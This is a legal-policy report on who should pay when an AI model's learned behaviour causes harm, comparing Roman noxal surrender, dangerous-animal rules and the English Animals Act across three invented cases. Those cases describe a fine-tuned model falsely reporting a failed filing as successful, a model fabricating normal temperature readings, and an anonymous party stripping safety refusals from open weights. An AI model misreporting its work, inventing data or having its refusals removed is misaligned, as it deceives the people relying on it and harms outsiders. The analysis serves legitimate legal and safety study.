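# Who should answer for harmful behaviour an AI model has learned: pretrainers, fine-tuners or deployers

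## How several parties shape one AI model, and what it means to answer for it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) model harms someone, the cause is sometimes a behaviour it learned in training that nobody intended. Courts then have to decide who is liable. For most products, the obvious candidate is the manufacturer. But an AI model often passes through several companies before it reaches its users: one trains the original, another trains it further for a special purpose, and a third deploys it. Each affects how the model behaves, and each can blame the others when something goes wrong. Courts and lawmakers have dealt with similar problems since Roman times, in disputes over slaves, animals and faulty goods, and their rules lead to at least five different answers.

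### What each party does to the model

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each unit in a network acts on the next. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that it does better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, explains that a model learns its tasks from data, unlike a conventional program, which follows instructions that somebody wrote.

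The pretrainer trains the original general model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular task.

A fine-tuner changes an existing model's weights by training it further. It may show the model worked examples from one field, such as radiology, or reward the outputs it likes and penalise the others. The pretrainer usually does a first round of fine-tuning itself, including the safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to play many different characters in pretraining, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If they are right, a harmful habit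 can easily come from both parties, because the pretrainer's data can supply a character that the fine-tuner's training then brings out.

The deployer puts the model into use and chooses its instructions, tools, users and safeguards. These choices can change the model's behaviour considerably, even though the weights stay the same. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank ways of customising a model from light to heavy. At the light end, a company only writes prompts or adjusts how random the answers are. Further up, it connects the model to its own documents. This can cause harm even if the model has learned no harmful behaviour, as in their example of a maintenance assistant that endangers workers by relying on an outdated manual. Fine-tuning is heavier still, and the heaviest is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Hacker and Holweg conclude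 that every output is a joint product of the original developer and whoever customised the model, which is true but gives a judge little help in dividing damages between them.

### Habits that nobody wrote down

A learned disposition is a tendency that a model acquires in training without anyone having written it as a rule. In one harmless case, OpenAI's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit grew in later models.

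OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used in training its "Nerdy" personality. The company had unknowingly given high marks to metaphors with creatures in them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. The rewards applied only to that personality, yet as creature mentions increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. Some of the model's outputs containing goblins then became training data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI therefore added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce the goblin mentions.

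So the episode contains a disposition and an instruction side by side. The instruction is a line of text. Anyone can read it, and OpenAI even published a command that removes it. The habit has no such line. It lies somewhere in the weights, and the company could find it only by comparing large numbers of outputs. More than twenty years ago Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, drew the same contrast between older AI programs, whose rules a programmer can inspect and correct, and neural networks, whose contents one can only infer by feeding in test patterns and watching what happens. (Researchers have since learned to read some of what goes on inside a network, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* such methods have seen little use in production systems.)

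OpenAI was able to find the cause of its goblins because it had trained the models, designed the rewards, kept the training data and monitored the traffic. If three companies had split that work, none would have held all the records.

### One company or several, hosted or released

Sometimes one company pretrains, fine-tunes and deploys a model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes this in-house pattern and two others. In one, a company builds its product on another firm's model, which it accesses through a programming interface. In the other, a supplier builds or fine-tunes a system for a particular customer.

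Real chains can be longer. Harvey, which makes AI for legal work, has previewed a model called Tenet, built on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Harvey and another firm, Fireworks, trained it further, and one of Harvey's aims is to let law firms build their own specialised models. A fine-tuner may also do some of the pretraining. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, based its Composer 2 on an earlier Kimi model. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* explains that Cursor first continued the pretraining on a mix of data heavy in code, then trained the model with rewards. Customers can't always tell whose model they have. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor's launch post did not name Kimi as the starting point.

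Legal writers often use only two roles. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes "providers" from "deployers", and Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer show in *Global AI Governance* that a company that fine-tunes a model can count as either. Fine-tuning needs a separate name because much of the dispute over learned behaviour concerns it.

How a model is distributed also affects what each party can do. With hosted access, the weights stay on the maker's computers and customers send requests to them. The host can watch for abuse, cut off a user, or correct a fault for everybody at once. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune the model this way, so a fine-tuner may change weights it never holds. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and alter them. The same model can be offered both ways. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 17 July 2026, and Krywko (2026),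 in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported its plan to release the weights within ten days.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that the developer no longer sees how people use the model, and that its corrections help only those who choose to install them. A malicious user can remove the safeguards through further training and share the result, and even fine-tuning on benign data can weaken them by accident. They add that running and retraining the largest models still takes serious computing power and skill, which limits who can do so.

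*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. It also cites an experiment suggesting that the pretrainer keeps some influence over a model after release. In that experiment, a model whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added later.

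### Three things "answer for" can mean

Answering for a harm can mean compensating the victim, deserving blame, or having a duty, before anything goes wrong, to prevent it. These often apply to different parties, though people confuse them. An employer pays for an employee's blunder without having blundered itself. A reckless engineer may deserve plenty of blame but pay nothing, because the company pays. A host that can correct a fault for every customer in an afternoon may have a duty to do so even if another company's training caused the fault.

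The five positions are mainly about compensation. Blame and prevention serve as reasons for making one party or another bear the loss.

Courts can order someone to compensate a victim on two main grounds, negligence and strict liability. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, so the victim has to show what a careful company would have done differently. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness or intent, and having been careful is no defence, but the victim must still connect the harm to the defendant's product, animal or activity. If neither ground applies, the victim bears the loss.

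Under joint and several liability, the victim may claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. The party that pays may then recover the others' shares from them, which is called contribution. Suppose a court holds a pretrainer, a fine-tuner and a deployer liable for 180,000 euros and sets their shares at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The victim may collect all 180,000 from the fine-tuner, who can then claim 90,000 from the pretrainer and 36,000 from the deployer. If the deployer has gone bankrupt, the missing 36,000 is a loss to the other two companies rather than to the victim.

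### Many hands, and a gap

According to two well-known arguments, it may be hard, or even unjust, to hold any one party responsible in situations like these. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) named the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson still thought individuals could be responsible. He rejected both blaming whoever stands at the top and blaming the group as a whole, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and what they willed, with close attention to their excuses. Matthias argued that machines that learn create a different problem. Normally the operator answers for a machine that works as specified and the manufacturer for one that does not, because each has control in those circumstances, but neither has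 that control when the machine learns. His example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. He argued that the manufacturer could not have predicted this and so cannot justly answer for it. He called this problem the responsibility gap.

Matthias's argument has force when applied to blame but is much weaker when applied to compensation. He makes it look stronger than it is by treating moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper. Strict liability has never required that the defendant could predict the particular accident, and Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. The bigger obstacle for the victim of an AI model may be that several companies could be responsible and each has a decent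 excuse, a problem Thompson described among officials.

### Three cases

This report applies the rules to three invented cases. In each, the victim is an outsider who has lost 180,000 euros, and the facts are settled, including some that a real court might struggle to establish.

In Case 1, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model deceptive on any subject. The pretrainer hosts a general model and lets customers fine-tune it on its servers. The fine-tuner trains it to write letters that settle insurance claims cheaply, using examples in which the writer leaves out facts that would help the claimant. The fine-tuner tests the model only on insurance letters, then sells it as a general office assistant. A bookkeeping firm, the deployer, has it file a client's application for an export refund. The upload fails, the model reports that all went well, the deadline passes, and the client loses the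 refund. The pretrainer's original model, given the same job, reports the failure.

In Case 2, the model picks up a tendency in pretraining that nobody notices until a deployer's setting brings it out. When the model has to complete a table and lacks a number, it tends to invent a plausible figure. A fine-tuner teaches it the vocabulary of logistics without strengthening or weakening the tendency. Neither the pretrainer nor the fine-tuner notices the problem, because their tests always let the model reply that it did not know. The deployer runs a cold store. It requires a full table of temperatures every ten minutes, and its software rejects any table with a blank. One weekend, a sensor and the cooling both fail. The model fills in normal readings until Monday, and a wholesaler's medicines spoil. Here too, the pretrainer hosts the model and could have corrected the tendency for everyone if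 it had known about it.

In Case 3, a pretrainer trains a model that reliably refuses to harass or defame people, and releases its weights openly. A fine-tuner working under a pseudonym, whom nobody can trace, removes the refusals and posts the altered weights with a note that plainly describes the change. A debt collector downloads them and sets the model to recover overdue bills. The model writes to the customers of a small online shop and falsely accuses the owner of fraud, and the shop loses 180,000 euros in orders. The unaltered model would have refused to write the letters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes, and Case 3 comes closest to that question.

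### Five positions

Several of the old rules concern slaves, and comparing AI to slaves has moral as well as technical limits. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) looks to Roman law for help with AI, but stresses that slaves were persons who thought and felt, and that Roman law offers no blueprint. Roman law does offer a long record of dividing losses caused by someone or something that acted on its own while belonging to another.

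Under the first position, the model's current owner pays, but only up to a cap, much as a Roman owner could hand over the slave or animal that did the wrong instead of paying for it (noxal surrender). Under the second, the keeper is liable, meaning whoever controls and uses the model, as with a dangerous animal. Under the third, the party that changed the model's behaviour bears the loss, much as Roman law let an owner sue anyone who corrupted his slave. Under the fourth, the original maker or seller is liable because it put the model on the market and should have disclosed or removed its faults. Under the fifth, each of these parties is liable to the victim for the whole loss, and they divide it among themselves afterwards.

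## The present owner pays or hands over the wrongdoer: Roman noxal surrender

If a Roman slave stole from a neighbour, the neighbour could sue the slave's owner. An owner who lost could either pay the damages or hand over the slave and owe nothing more. He had the same choice if his ox gored someone. The name noxal surrender comes from *noxa*, a Latin word for the wrongdoer. The rule goes back at least to the Twelve Tables, the Roman code of about 450 BC.

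The rule lets the victim sue whoever owns the wrongdoer now, and limits that owner's loss to what the wrongdoer is worth. For AI, making the present owner the defendant has much to offer, but the limit works badly, mainly because anyone who holds a model can copy it.

### How the choice worked

Most of the detail comes from the Digest, a collection of extracts from earlier jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in AD 533. S. P. Scott's translation, *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), is loose in places, but on the main points it agrees with J. B. Moyle's more careful translation of *Book IV* of Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook for law students. In both, the owner chooses whether to pay or hand over the wrongdoer, and can wait until he has lost the case to decide.

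Buckland (1908), in *The Roman Law of Slavery*, traces the system to private vengeance. At first the two sides could agree to settle for money, and later the victim gained a right to demand it. Surrender gradually lost its vengeful purpose, until some jurists treated the payment as the main debt.

The classical jurists show no sign of knowing this history, and they gave a different reason for the rule. Gaius, writing in the second century, argues in his *Fourth Commentary* that it would be unjust for a slave's misconduct to cost the owner more than the slave's body, and Justinian's textbook repeats the argument. The argument is rather weak because it doesn't explain why the victim, who had even less to do with the slave, should bear the rest of the loss.

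The claim followed the wrongdoer. Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, writes that the victim of an animal sues the person who owns it now, not the person who owned it when it did the damage. The same rule applied to slaves. A buyer could be liable for a theft the slave had committed under a previous owner, however long ago it had happened. If the owner freed the slave, the victim sued the freed slave directly. If the owner had only lent the slave to someone, the victim still sued the owner.

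Since the claim depended on the wrongdoer, it could also disappear. If an animal died before the parties had formally fixed the issue for trial, the claim died with it, and the same was true of a slave. If somebody killed the animal after that point, the owner could no longer surrender it. He then had to pay the damages or pass on his own claim against the killer. (Ulpian insists that an owner surrender an animal alive. Gaius, in a damaged passage, allows an owner to free himself by handing over a dead slave's body.)

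This tempted owners to get rid of the slave before the trial. The jurist Julian even held that an owner who abandoned a thieving slave was free of liability, because the slave no longer belonged to him. To counter evasion, the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil cases, gave the victim two options if a defendant denied having the slave in his power. The victim could make him swear to it, or could sue for the full damages, with no option of surrender, and win by proving that the defendant had the slave or had dishonestly got rid of him.

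### The owner who knew

The limit protected only an owner who had not known what his slave was doing. According to Ulpian, if a slave killed someone with his owner's knowledge, the owner owed the full amount, as though he had done the killing himself. Paul, another jurist in the Digest, concludes that knowledge counts only where the owner could have prevented the wrong. An owner who sees his slave injure someone on the far side of a river, for example, knows what is happening but can't stop it.

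An owner who had stood by could not escape liability by selling the slave. Ulpian writes that it was enough that he owned the slave when he failed to step in. Scott's translation misleadingly makes the owner liable if he sells or frees the slave "and the slave should die", as if both had to happen. The Latin gives sale, freedom and death as alternatives, and the owner is still liable after any of them.

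Another passage in the same title seems to contradict this. It reports the jurist Pomponius's view that once the victim has sued the buyer, he can no longer sue the seller who knew. The two passages are consistent if the victim could sue either of them but not both, with the seller owing the full penalty and the buyer free to pay or surrender the slave. Paul supports this reading, since he writes that where an owner was liable on both grounds, the victim chose one penalty and gave up the other. A victim who chose to prove knowledge and failed could not then demand the slave, though he could change his mind while the trial was still going on.

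Applied to AI, the rule would make a host pay the whole loss if it saw its model deceiving customers and could have corrected it. Selling the model afterwards would not reduce what the host owed. But the rule also gives owners a reason not to monitor their models, because a company that reviews its model's conversations may learn enough to lose the limit on its liability, while one that keeps no records can still plead ignorance. To remove that incentive, a modern version would have to treat an owner that should have known about the behaviour as if it had known.

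### What the limit does to the owner's incentives

Let D be the damages and V the value of the wrongdoer. An owner who did not know loses

L = min(D, V),

the smaller of the two. Take damages of 180,000 euros, the loss in each of the three cases. If the wrongdoer is worth 500,000 euros, the owner pays the 180,000 and keeps it, and the victim recovers everything. If the wrongdoer is worth 30,000 euros, the owner hands it over. The victim then has something worth 30,000 euros and bears the other 150,000. (In Rome, D could be larger than the loss. A thief owed at least double the value of what he had stolen, so the limit mattered sooner.)

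The limit also affects how careful the owner will be. Suppose a test costs 5,000 euros and cuts the chance of the accident from 10 to 5 per cent. On average it prevents 9,000 euros of harm (5 per cent of 180,000), so it is worth doing. An owner whose model is worth 500,000 euros saves that full 9,000 and will run the test. An owner whose model is worth 30,000 euros saves only 1,500, and won't. In general, an owner who looks only at his own costs takes a precaution costing c, which lowers the chance of harm by q, if

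c < q × min(D, V).

The precaution is worth taking for the owner and the victim together whenever c is less than q × D. In this example, the owner stops testing once the model's value falls below 100,000 euros. The rule therefore gives the weakest incentive to owners of cheap models, which may do as much harm as expensive ones.

The Roman rule was stricter for repeated wrongs than the formula suggests. Gaius says that an owner who paid for one wrong and kept the slave was liable again for the next. If the slave was worth 30,000 and damages were 20,000 each time, the second payment would bring the total above the slave's value. An owner who expected more trouble therefore did better to hand the slave over at once. A learned disposition is likely to cause harm repeatedly, so this feature of the rule suits AI quite well.

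The Roman rule for several victims suits an AI model much less. Ulpian held that a slave should go to the first claimant to obtain judgment, and that those who won later could not enforce their judgments. If ten victims each lost 180,000 euros through a model worth 500,000, the owner would surrender it to the first to win, who would get far more than she lost, and the other nine would get nothing. This was perhaps tolerable when the wrongdoer was one person, but a popular model can repeat the same mistake with thousands of people in an afternoon.

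### A defendant the victim can find

The best argument for the rule is that it spares the victim an investigation. A slave might have grown up in one household, been taught his trade in a second and learned to steal in a third. The person he robbed only had to find out who owned the slave now, not which household was to blame.

The victim of an AI model would benefit even more. In Case 1, the client would have to discover that the trouble began with training examples about insurance claims, at a company she has never dealt with. Under the noxal rule she can leave all that to the owner, who has contracts with the companies further up the chain and can demand their records. Roman buyers had some protection of this kind, since sellers had to tell them about a slave's outstanding liabilities. (That duty belongs with the fourth position.)

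A drawback of the rule is that liability passes to the buyer along with the goods. A company that trains a model carelessly, without knowing about the fault, is free of noxal claims as soon as it sells the model. It will suffer for its carelessness only if buyers can spot risky models and pay less for them, which they often can't do when a disposition shows up only after months of use.

The present owner can also be hard to identify. One company may hold the rights to a model while a second runs it on its computers and a third pays a monthly fee to use it. Customers may not even know whose model they are using, as with Cursor's Composer 2. The Roman rule about loans helps a little. Someone who only subscribes to a hosted model resembles a borrower, so the victim should claim against the company that can withdraw the model. Open weights are easier in one respect, because each downloader holds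 its own copy and can answer for what that copy does.

For AI models, the rule that a claim ends when the wrongdoer dies would have to be dropped. Companies routinely retire old models, and an owner can delete a small fine-tuned model in seconds. If deletion before trial ended the claim, an owner facing a large one would delete the model at once, destroying the best evidence of how it learned the behaviour. Retraining raises a similar problem, because a slave who gave up stealing was still the same man, but an owner who changes a model's weights after the accident could argue that the wrongdoer no longer exists. The praetor made owners who dishonestly disposed of a slave liable for full damages, with no option of surrender, and this would be a sensible rule for both deletion and retraining.

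### Surrendering something that can be copied

A Roman owner who handed over a slave lost about as much as the victim gained, because only one household could have the slave at a time. A single figure, V, could therefore stand for both. With an AI model, the owner's loss and the victim's gain are separate amounts.

If the owner only has to hand over a copy of the model, it can keep its own and carry on business as before. It loses almost nothing by surrendering, so it will do so every time. The victim receives an enormous file that she may need expensive chips to run, and if the weights are already public, she could have downloaded them anyway. A competitor might pay a fortune for a copy of a secret leading model, but a court would presumably make the victim keep it secret, so she couldn't sell it.

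Now suppose the owner has to give up the model entirely, by deleting every copy or transferring all its rights. For a leading model that may cost billions, and no owner would do it to avoid a debt of 180,000 euros. The owner would pay the debt instead, so in practice it would face ordinary strict liability, and the limit would matter only if the damages also ran into billions.

The Roman choice would therefore give the victim nothing if the owner could hand over a copy, and the owner of a leading model would have little real choice if it had to give up every copy. The choice would matter mainly for small, specialised models worth less than the damage they do. Even then, a victim who accepted the model would become its present owner and have to answer for any further harm it caused.

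A further difficulty is deciding what the owner should surrender. Fine-tuning sometimes changes all of a model's weights, and sometimes leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which works only with the base model. If the harmful behaviour comes from the adapter, the owner will naturally offer the adapter.

The Roman jurist Paul discusses a similar case, in which a slave captains a ship and has a slave of his own among the crew. If the sailor causes damage, the owner surrenders the sailor. If the captain ordered or knowingly allowed the damage, the claim concerns the captain. By that reasoning, the owner in Case 1 would surrender the adapter, because the original model behaves honestly, and the owner in Case 2 would surrender the base model, where the tendency began.

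But the sailor could work for a new master, whereas an adapter is useless without its base model. Other passages point towards surrendering the whole. Ulpian did not allow a part-owner to hand over only his share of a slave, and Paul writes that if a third party had the right to use the slave, the judge had to ensure that the victim received that right too. Applying this to a hosted base model would mean cutting off every other customer because one company had trained an adapter on misleading insurance letters, and a court seems unlikely to do that over a missed tax deadline.

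### Deodands and deletion orders

English law had its own form of forfeiture, the deodand. If an object or animal caused someone's death, the Crown could claim it or its value. The inquest jury set the value, and the owner usually paid in money. Deodands became awkward when the things that killed people grew more expensive, as they did with the railways. After a train crashed in the Sonning cutting on Christmas Eve 1841, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and trucks. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave the families of people killed through someone else's fault a right to claim damages.

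The amount of a deodand depended on the value of the object that caused the death, regardless of the family's loss or how careful the owner had been. An owner might pay a few pounds for a death under a farm cart but hundreds for one under a locomotive. The family had no right to the money. Forfeiting an AI model would produce the same oddities on a much larger scale.

Something similar already happens in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed from users' photos. In 2023 the FTC brought a case against the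 pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using such systems for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the models built from them.

The Rite Aid case is the closer of the two to noxal surrender, because the system itself had behaved badly. However, the company could not pay to keep the models, and the customers did not receive them. Deletion served the duty to prevent harm by stopping further false matches, but it did not compensate the people already harmed by one. A court could order the pretrainer in Case 2 to correct or withdraw its model, but would still have to decide who pays for the spoiled medicines.

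### Borrowing from the law of slavery

Lawyers who look to Roman slavery for help with AI have mostly preferred a different device. Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, mentions noxal surrender only in a footnote to SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008). He calls it a blunt instrument because the harm a slave did was unrelated to the slave's value. However, he wonders whether someone injured by a robot might one day have the right to take it.

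Katz is more interested in the *peculium*, a fund that legally belonged to the master but that the slave managed as his own. Someone who made a contract with the slave could sue the master up to the value of the fund, even if the master had forbidden the deal. Katz proposes a similar fund for software agents that buy and sell. A public register would show each agent's owner, the size of its fund and any claims pending against it, and an insurer or bank would guarantee the money. Registering an agent would limit its owner's liability, which would otherwise cover everything the agent did.

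Heine and Quintavalla report that the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has also considered a "digital peculium" for AI. They think the fund has had too much attention, since it was only part of a larger system. For example, a master who put a slave in charge of a ship or a shop was liable without limit for business within that appointment. If a master profited from a deal he knew nothing about, the other party could claim from him because of that profit. Heine and Quintavalla would apply this second rule where a person and an AI system work so closely together that nobody can tell which of them went wrong. The owner who took the profit would pay, and could then try to recover the money from the producer or programmer.

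A fund repairs the worst fault of noxal surrender. The owner's loss becomes min(D, F), where F is a sum that the law can fix in advance, so it no longer depends on what a copy of the model is worth. With a fund of 200,000 euros for each claim, every victim in the three cases would recover in full. But the Romans designed the peculium for people who chose to do business with a slave and could refuse if they doubted the fund. The wholesaler in Case 2 and the shop owner in Case 3 made no such choice. A register might reassure a trading partner, but it would only show these two victims the limit on what they could recover.

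Other scholars of Roman law reject the whole comparison because slaves were human beings, even though the law treated them partly as things. Some people would like the law to treat AI systems partly as persons, but these scholars regard the systems as things. The noxal rules themselves show the difference. A freed slave had to answer personally for what he had done in slavery. A surrendered slave who raised enough money to make good the harm could apply to the praetor for his freedom, even against his new master's wishes. Justinian's textbook condemns as inhuman the old practice of surrendering sons and daughters, but keeps the rule for slaves.

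There was also no typical Roman slave to compare an AI system with. Schermaier (2023), in *The Position of Roman Slaves*, describes slaves ranging from people condemned to slavery as a punishment to the emperor's slaves, some of whom were rich and influential. Most slaves lived short, miserable lives on large estates or in mines and quarries. He warns that modern ideas about slavery, many of which come from the transatlantic slave trade, distort how we read the Roman texts. The AI literature tends to start from the trusted slave who ran a business, which leaves out most enslaved people.

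Critics also raise a legal objection: an owner was liable because the slave had committed a wrong, and a machine can't commit one because it lacks the right kind of mind. This objection is less convincing because Roman law also made owners liable for their animals. Ulpian accepts that an animal cannot do wrong in law, since it lacks reason, but he still makes its owner pay or surrender it for certain kinds of behaviour. He also lets the claim follow the animal to a new owner. A legislator who wants victims to be able to sue the present owner can therefore borrow the rule from Roman animal law, without comparing machines to slaves.

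A more practical complaint is that focusing on the wrongdoer distracts from the companies that built it. This is a fair criticism of the noxal rule, under which the victim can quickly identify a defendant, but the present owner is left to settle matters with the fine-tuner and the pretrainer as best it can.

### The outcome in the three cases

In Case 1, suppose the fine-tuner owns the altered weights that the pretrainer hosts. The fine-tuner must pay 180,000 euros or surrender the weights. If handing over a copy counts as surrender, the client gets almost nothing. If the fine-tuner must give up every copy, it pays in full as long as the assistant is worth more than 180,000 euros.

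In Case 2, the pretrainer owns the model, and the deployer is like someone who has borrowed a slave. Handing over one copy would again give the wholesaler almost nothing. Giving up every copy would cost the pretrainer far more than 180,000 euros, so it would pay instead.

In Case 3, the debt collector owns its copy and can replace it with a free download, so surrender costs it nothing and the shop bears the loss. If the collector knew about the letters and could have stopped them, it owes all 180,000 euros.

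## The keeper answers: rules for dangerous animals

A Roman owner could hand over a goring ox, a practice called noxal surrender, and owe nothing more. Under modern law, the keeper must pay for all the harm the animal does, even if the damages are many times what the animal is worth. In exchange, keepers are often not liable if they did not know that an ordinary animal was dangerous. Applied to AI, this approach would give many victims more than noxal surrender would. But it would be hard to decide what the keeper has to know, and who counts as the keeper when a model runs on one company's computers and does another company's work.

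### The ox with a habit of goring

The idea that an owner's knowledge matters is old. In Exodus 21, if an ox gores someone to death, the people must stone the ox, but the owner goes free. But if the ox had a habit of goring and its owner had been warned and hadn't kept it in, he may be put to death too, or pay a ransom for his life.

The rule for property is milder. If one man's ox kills another's, the two owners sell the live ox and share the money and the carcass. If the ox was known to gore, its owner must replace the dead ox and gets only the carcass in return. Suppose each ox is worth 100 shekels alive and 20 dead. If the owners share, each ends up with 60 shekels and loses 40. If the habit was known, the owner of the goring ox bears the whole loss of 80.

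The rabbis later worked out what counted as a known habit. Under the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about AD 200, the owner of an ox known to gore people but not animals paid in full when it gored a person, but only half when it gored an animal. The fine-tuner in Case 1 is in much the same position, because it knew that its model left awkward facts out of insurance letters, but not that it would lie about a tax filing.

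### Behaviour contrary to nature

Under Roman law, by contrast, Ulpian makes the owner liable in *The Digest or Pandects* when an animal does damage contrary to its nature. His examples include a horse that habitually kicks and an ox that habitually butts, so he must mean the nature of tame animals in general, not of the individual. Someone who pats a horse and is kicked can sue the owner, but if the horse kicks because somebody has hurt it, the claim is against the person who hurt it. That kind of case belongs with the third position.

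The owner also escapes this claim if the handler was at fault, for example if a mule throws off its load because the driver was careless or overloaded it. The same applies if a dog breaks away from the person leading it, when someone else could have held it or it should not have been taken through that place. In the dog's case, Ulpian makes the person leading it liable instead.

The deployer in Case 2 looks rather like the driver who overloaded the mule, because its software rejected any table with a blank and the model responded as it always does under that pressure. In Case 1, the bookkeeping firm gave the assistant an ordinary task and the assistant lied about it, which is closer to the horse that kicks when someone pats it. The comparison is strained, though, since a model that can play many characters has no obvious nature to depart from.

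Ulpian excludes wild beasts from the claim because they are naturally fierce. He adds that if a bear escapes, nobody can sue its former owner, who stopped owning it when it got away. On its own, this would have left the owner of a bear less liable than the owner of a mule, but a separate edict filled much of the gap. The aediles, the magistrates who looked after Rome's streets and markets, forbade anyone to keep a dog, boar, wolf, bear, panther, lion or other dangerous animal where people regularly passed, even if it was tied up. Anyone who broke the rule paid 200 gold coins if the animal killed a free person, a fair sum set by the judge if it injured one, and double the loss for other damage.

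Under this edict, the keeper was at fault for keeping the animal in the wrong place, whether or not it had behaved badly before. An equivalent rule for AI would cover where a deployer chose to use a model. A company that put an untested model in charge of medicines or payments would have to pay for the harm, whoever had trained the model.

### Wild animals and tame ones

The English doctrine of scienter, named after the keeper's knowledge, covered both wild animals and tame animals with known dangerous habits. As Mulheron (2016) explains in *Liability for animals*, the law presumed that anyone who kept a wild animal, such as a bear or an elephant, knew it was dangerous, and did not let him prove otherwise. If the animal was tame, such as a dog or a horse, the victim had to prove that the keeper actually knew of that particular animal's vicious tendency. A keeper who had learned of the danger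 without a previous bite was liable for a dog's first bite, despite the common saying that the law gave every dog one free bite.

Some animals were hard to classify as wild or tame. In 1940 the Court of Appeal had to classify a camel that had crushed a zoo visitor's hand while he was feeding it apples. Experts testified that camels work for people as domestic animals and have no natural tendency to bite them. The court held that the camel was tame, and the visitor lost because the zoo did not know that this one was dangerous.

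A keeper could also be liable because of what someone else knew about the animal. In one case, a nine-year-old girl's knowledge was enough to make her father liable.

### The Animals Act, step by step

Parliament replaced scienter in England and Wales with the *Animals Act 1971*, which keeps two classes of animal but defines them differently. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. Camels therefore no longer count as tame just because they have been safe in other countries. Under section 2(1), the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for any damage it does, even if he caged it securely and sincerely thought it was harmless.

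All other animals come under section 2(2), where the victim has to satisfy three conditions. One concerns danger: the damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it. Another concerns abnormality: the danger must come from characteristics that are not normal in the species, or are normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The last concerns knowledge: the keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, must have known of those characteristics. (A child's knowledge can still count, if the child is under sixteen, belongs to the keeper's household and is also a keeper.)

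A keeper has a defence if the damage was entirely the victim's own fault or the victim willingly accepted the risk, and sometimes if the victim was trespassing. None of these defences would work against the outsiders in the three cases.

Strict liability helps victims because negligence claims over animals usually fail. Mulheron describes a Great Dane weighing about 80 kilograms that bounded up to a runner in a Leeds park. The man fell down a slope and badly broke his ankle. The court found that the owner had not been negligent, because the dog had never done anything like it before. A company could use the same defence if its model had learned a harmful disposition that nobody had noticed.

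### The horses that bolted

The abnormality condition has caused much trouble, and the leading case is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in Devon, something terrified three horses in a field. They broke through an electric fence and a wooden one and ran for about a mile, and one of them collided with Hossein Mirvahedy's car on a main road, seriously injuring him. His negligence claim failed because he could not prove that the owners had fenced the field badly. The horse was not unusual either, since any horse will bolt if it is frightened enough.

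The judges held, by three votes to two, that keepers are strictly liable for behaviour that is normal for the species in the circumstances. Horses panic and crash through obstacles only in particular circumstances, and these owners knew that.

The trial judge had objected that any circumstances can be described as "particular", so a condition meant to limit liability would hardly limit it. Lord Nicholls admitted that most dangerous behaviour would satisfy the condition, but thought some cases would not. For example, if a cow stumbles and falls on someone, the danger comes from its weight, which is a normal characteristic of cows at all times and not only in particular circumstances.

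A claim failed for this reason in the High Court's *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022). A passenger suffered a severe brain injury when a taxi hit a horse that had wandered from its field onto a dual carriageway before dawn. The judge found that the horse had been calm, and was standing still or barely moving. The accident happened because a large animal was in the road, not because it had panicked, so the owner was not liable under the Act. This is hard to defend as policy, because a driver who hits a horse can recover without proving fault if the horse was terrified but not if it was calm.

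### Is a model a species?

To apply this scheme to AI, a legislator would have to decide what counts as a species of model. They could treat a general model as the species and a fine-tuned version as an individual with unusual traits. The three cases then fit the scheme well. The assistant in Case 1 lies about a failed upload, which the original model does not do, so it resembles a vicious dog of a placid breed. Case 2 resembles the bolting horses, because the model invents figures only in particular circumstances, when it has to complete a table and lacks a number. The model in Case 3 lacks the refusals normal for its species.

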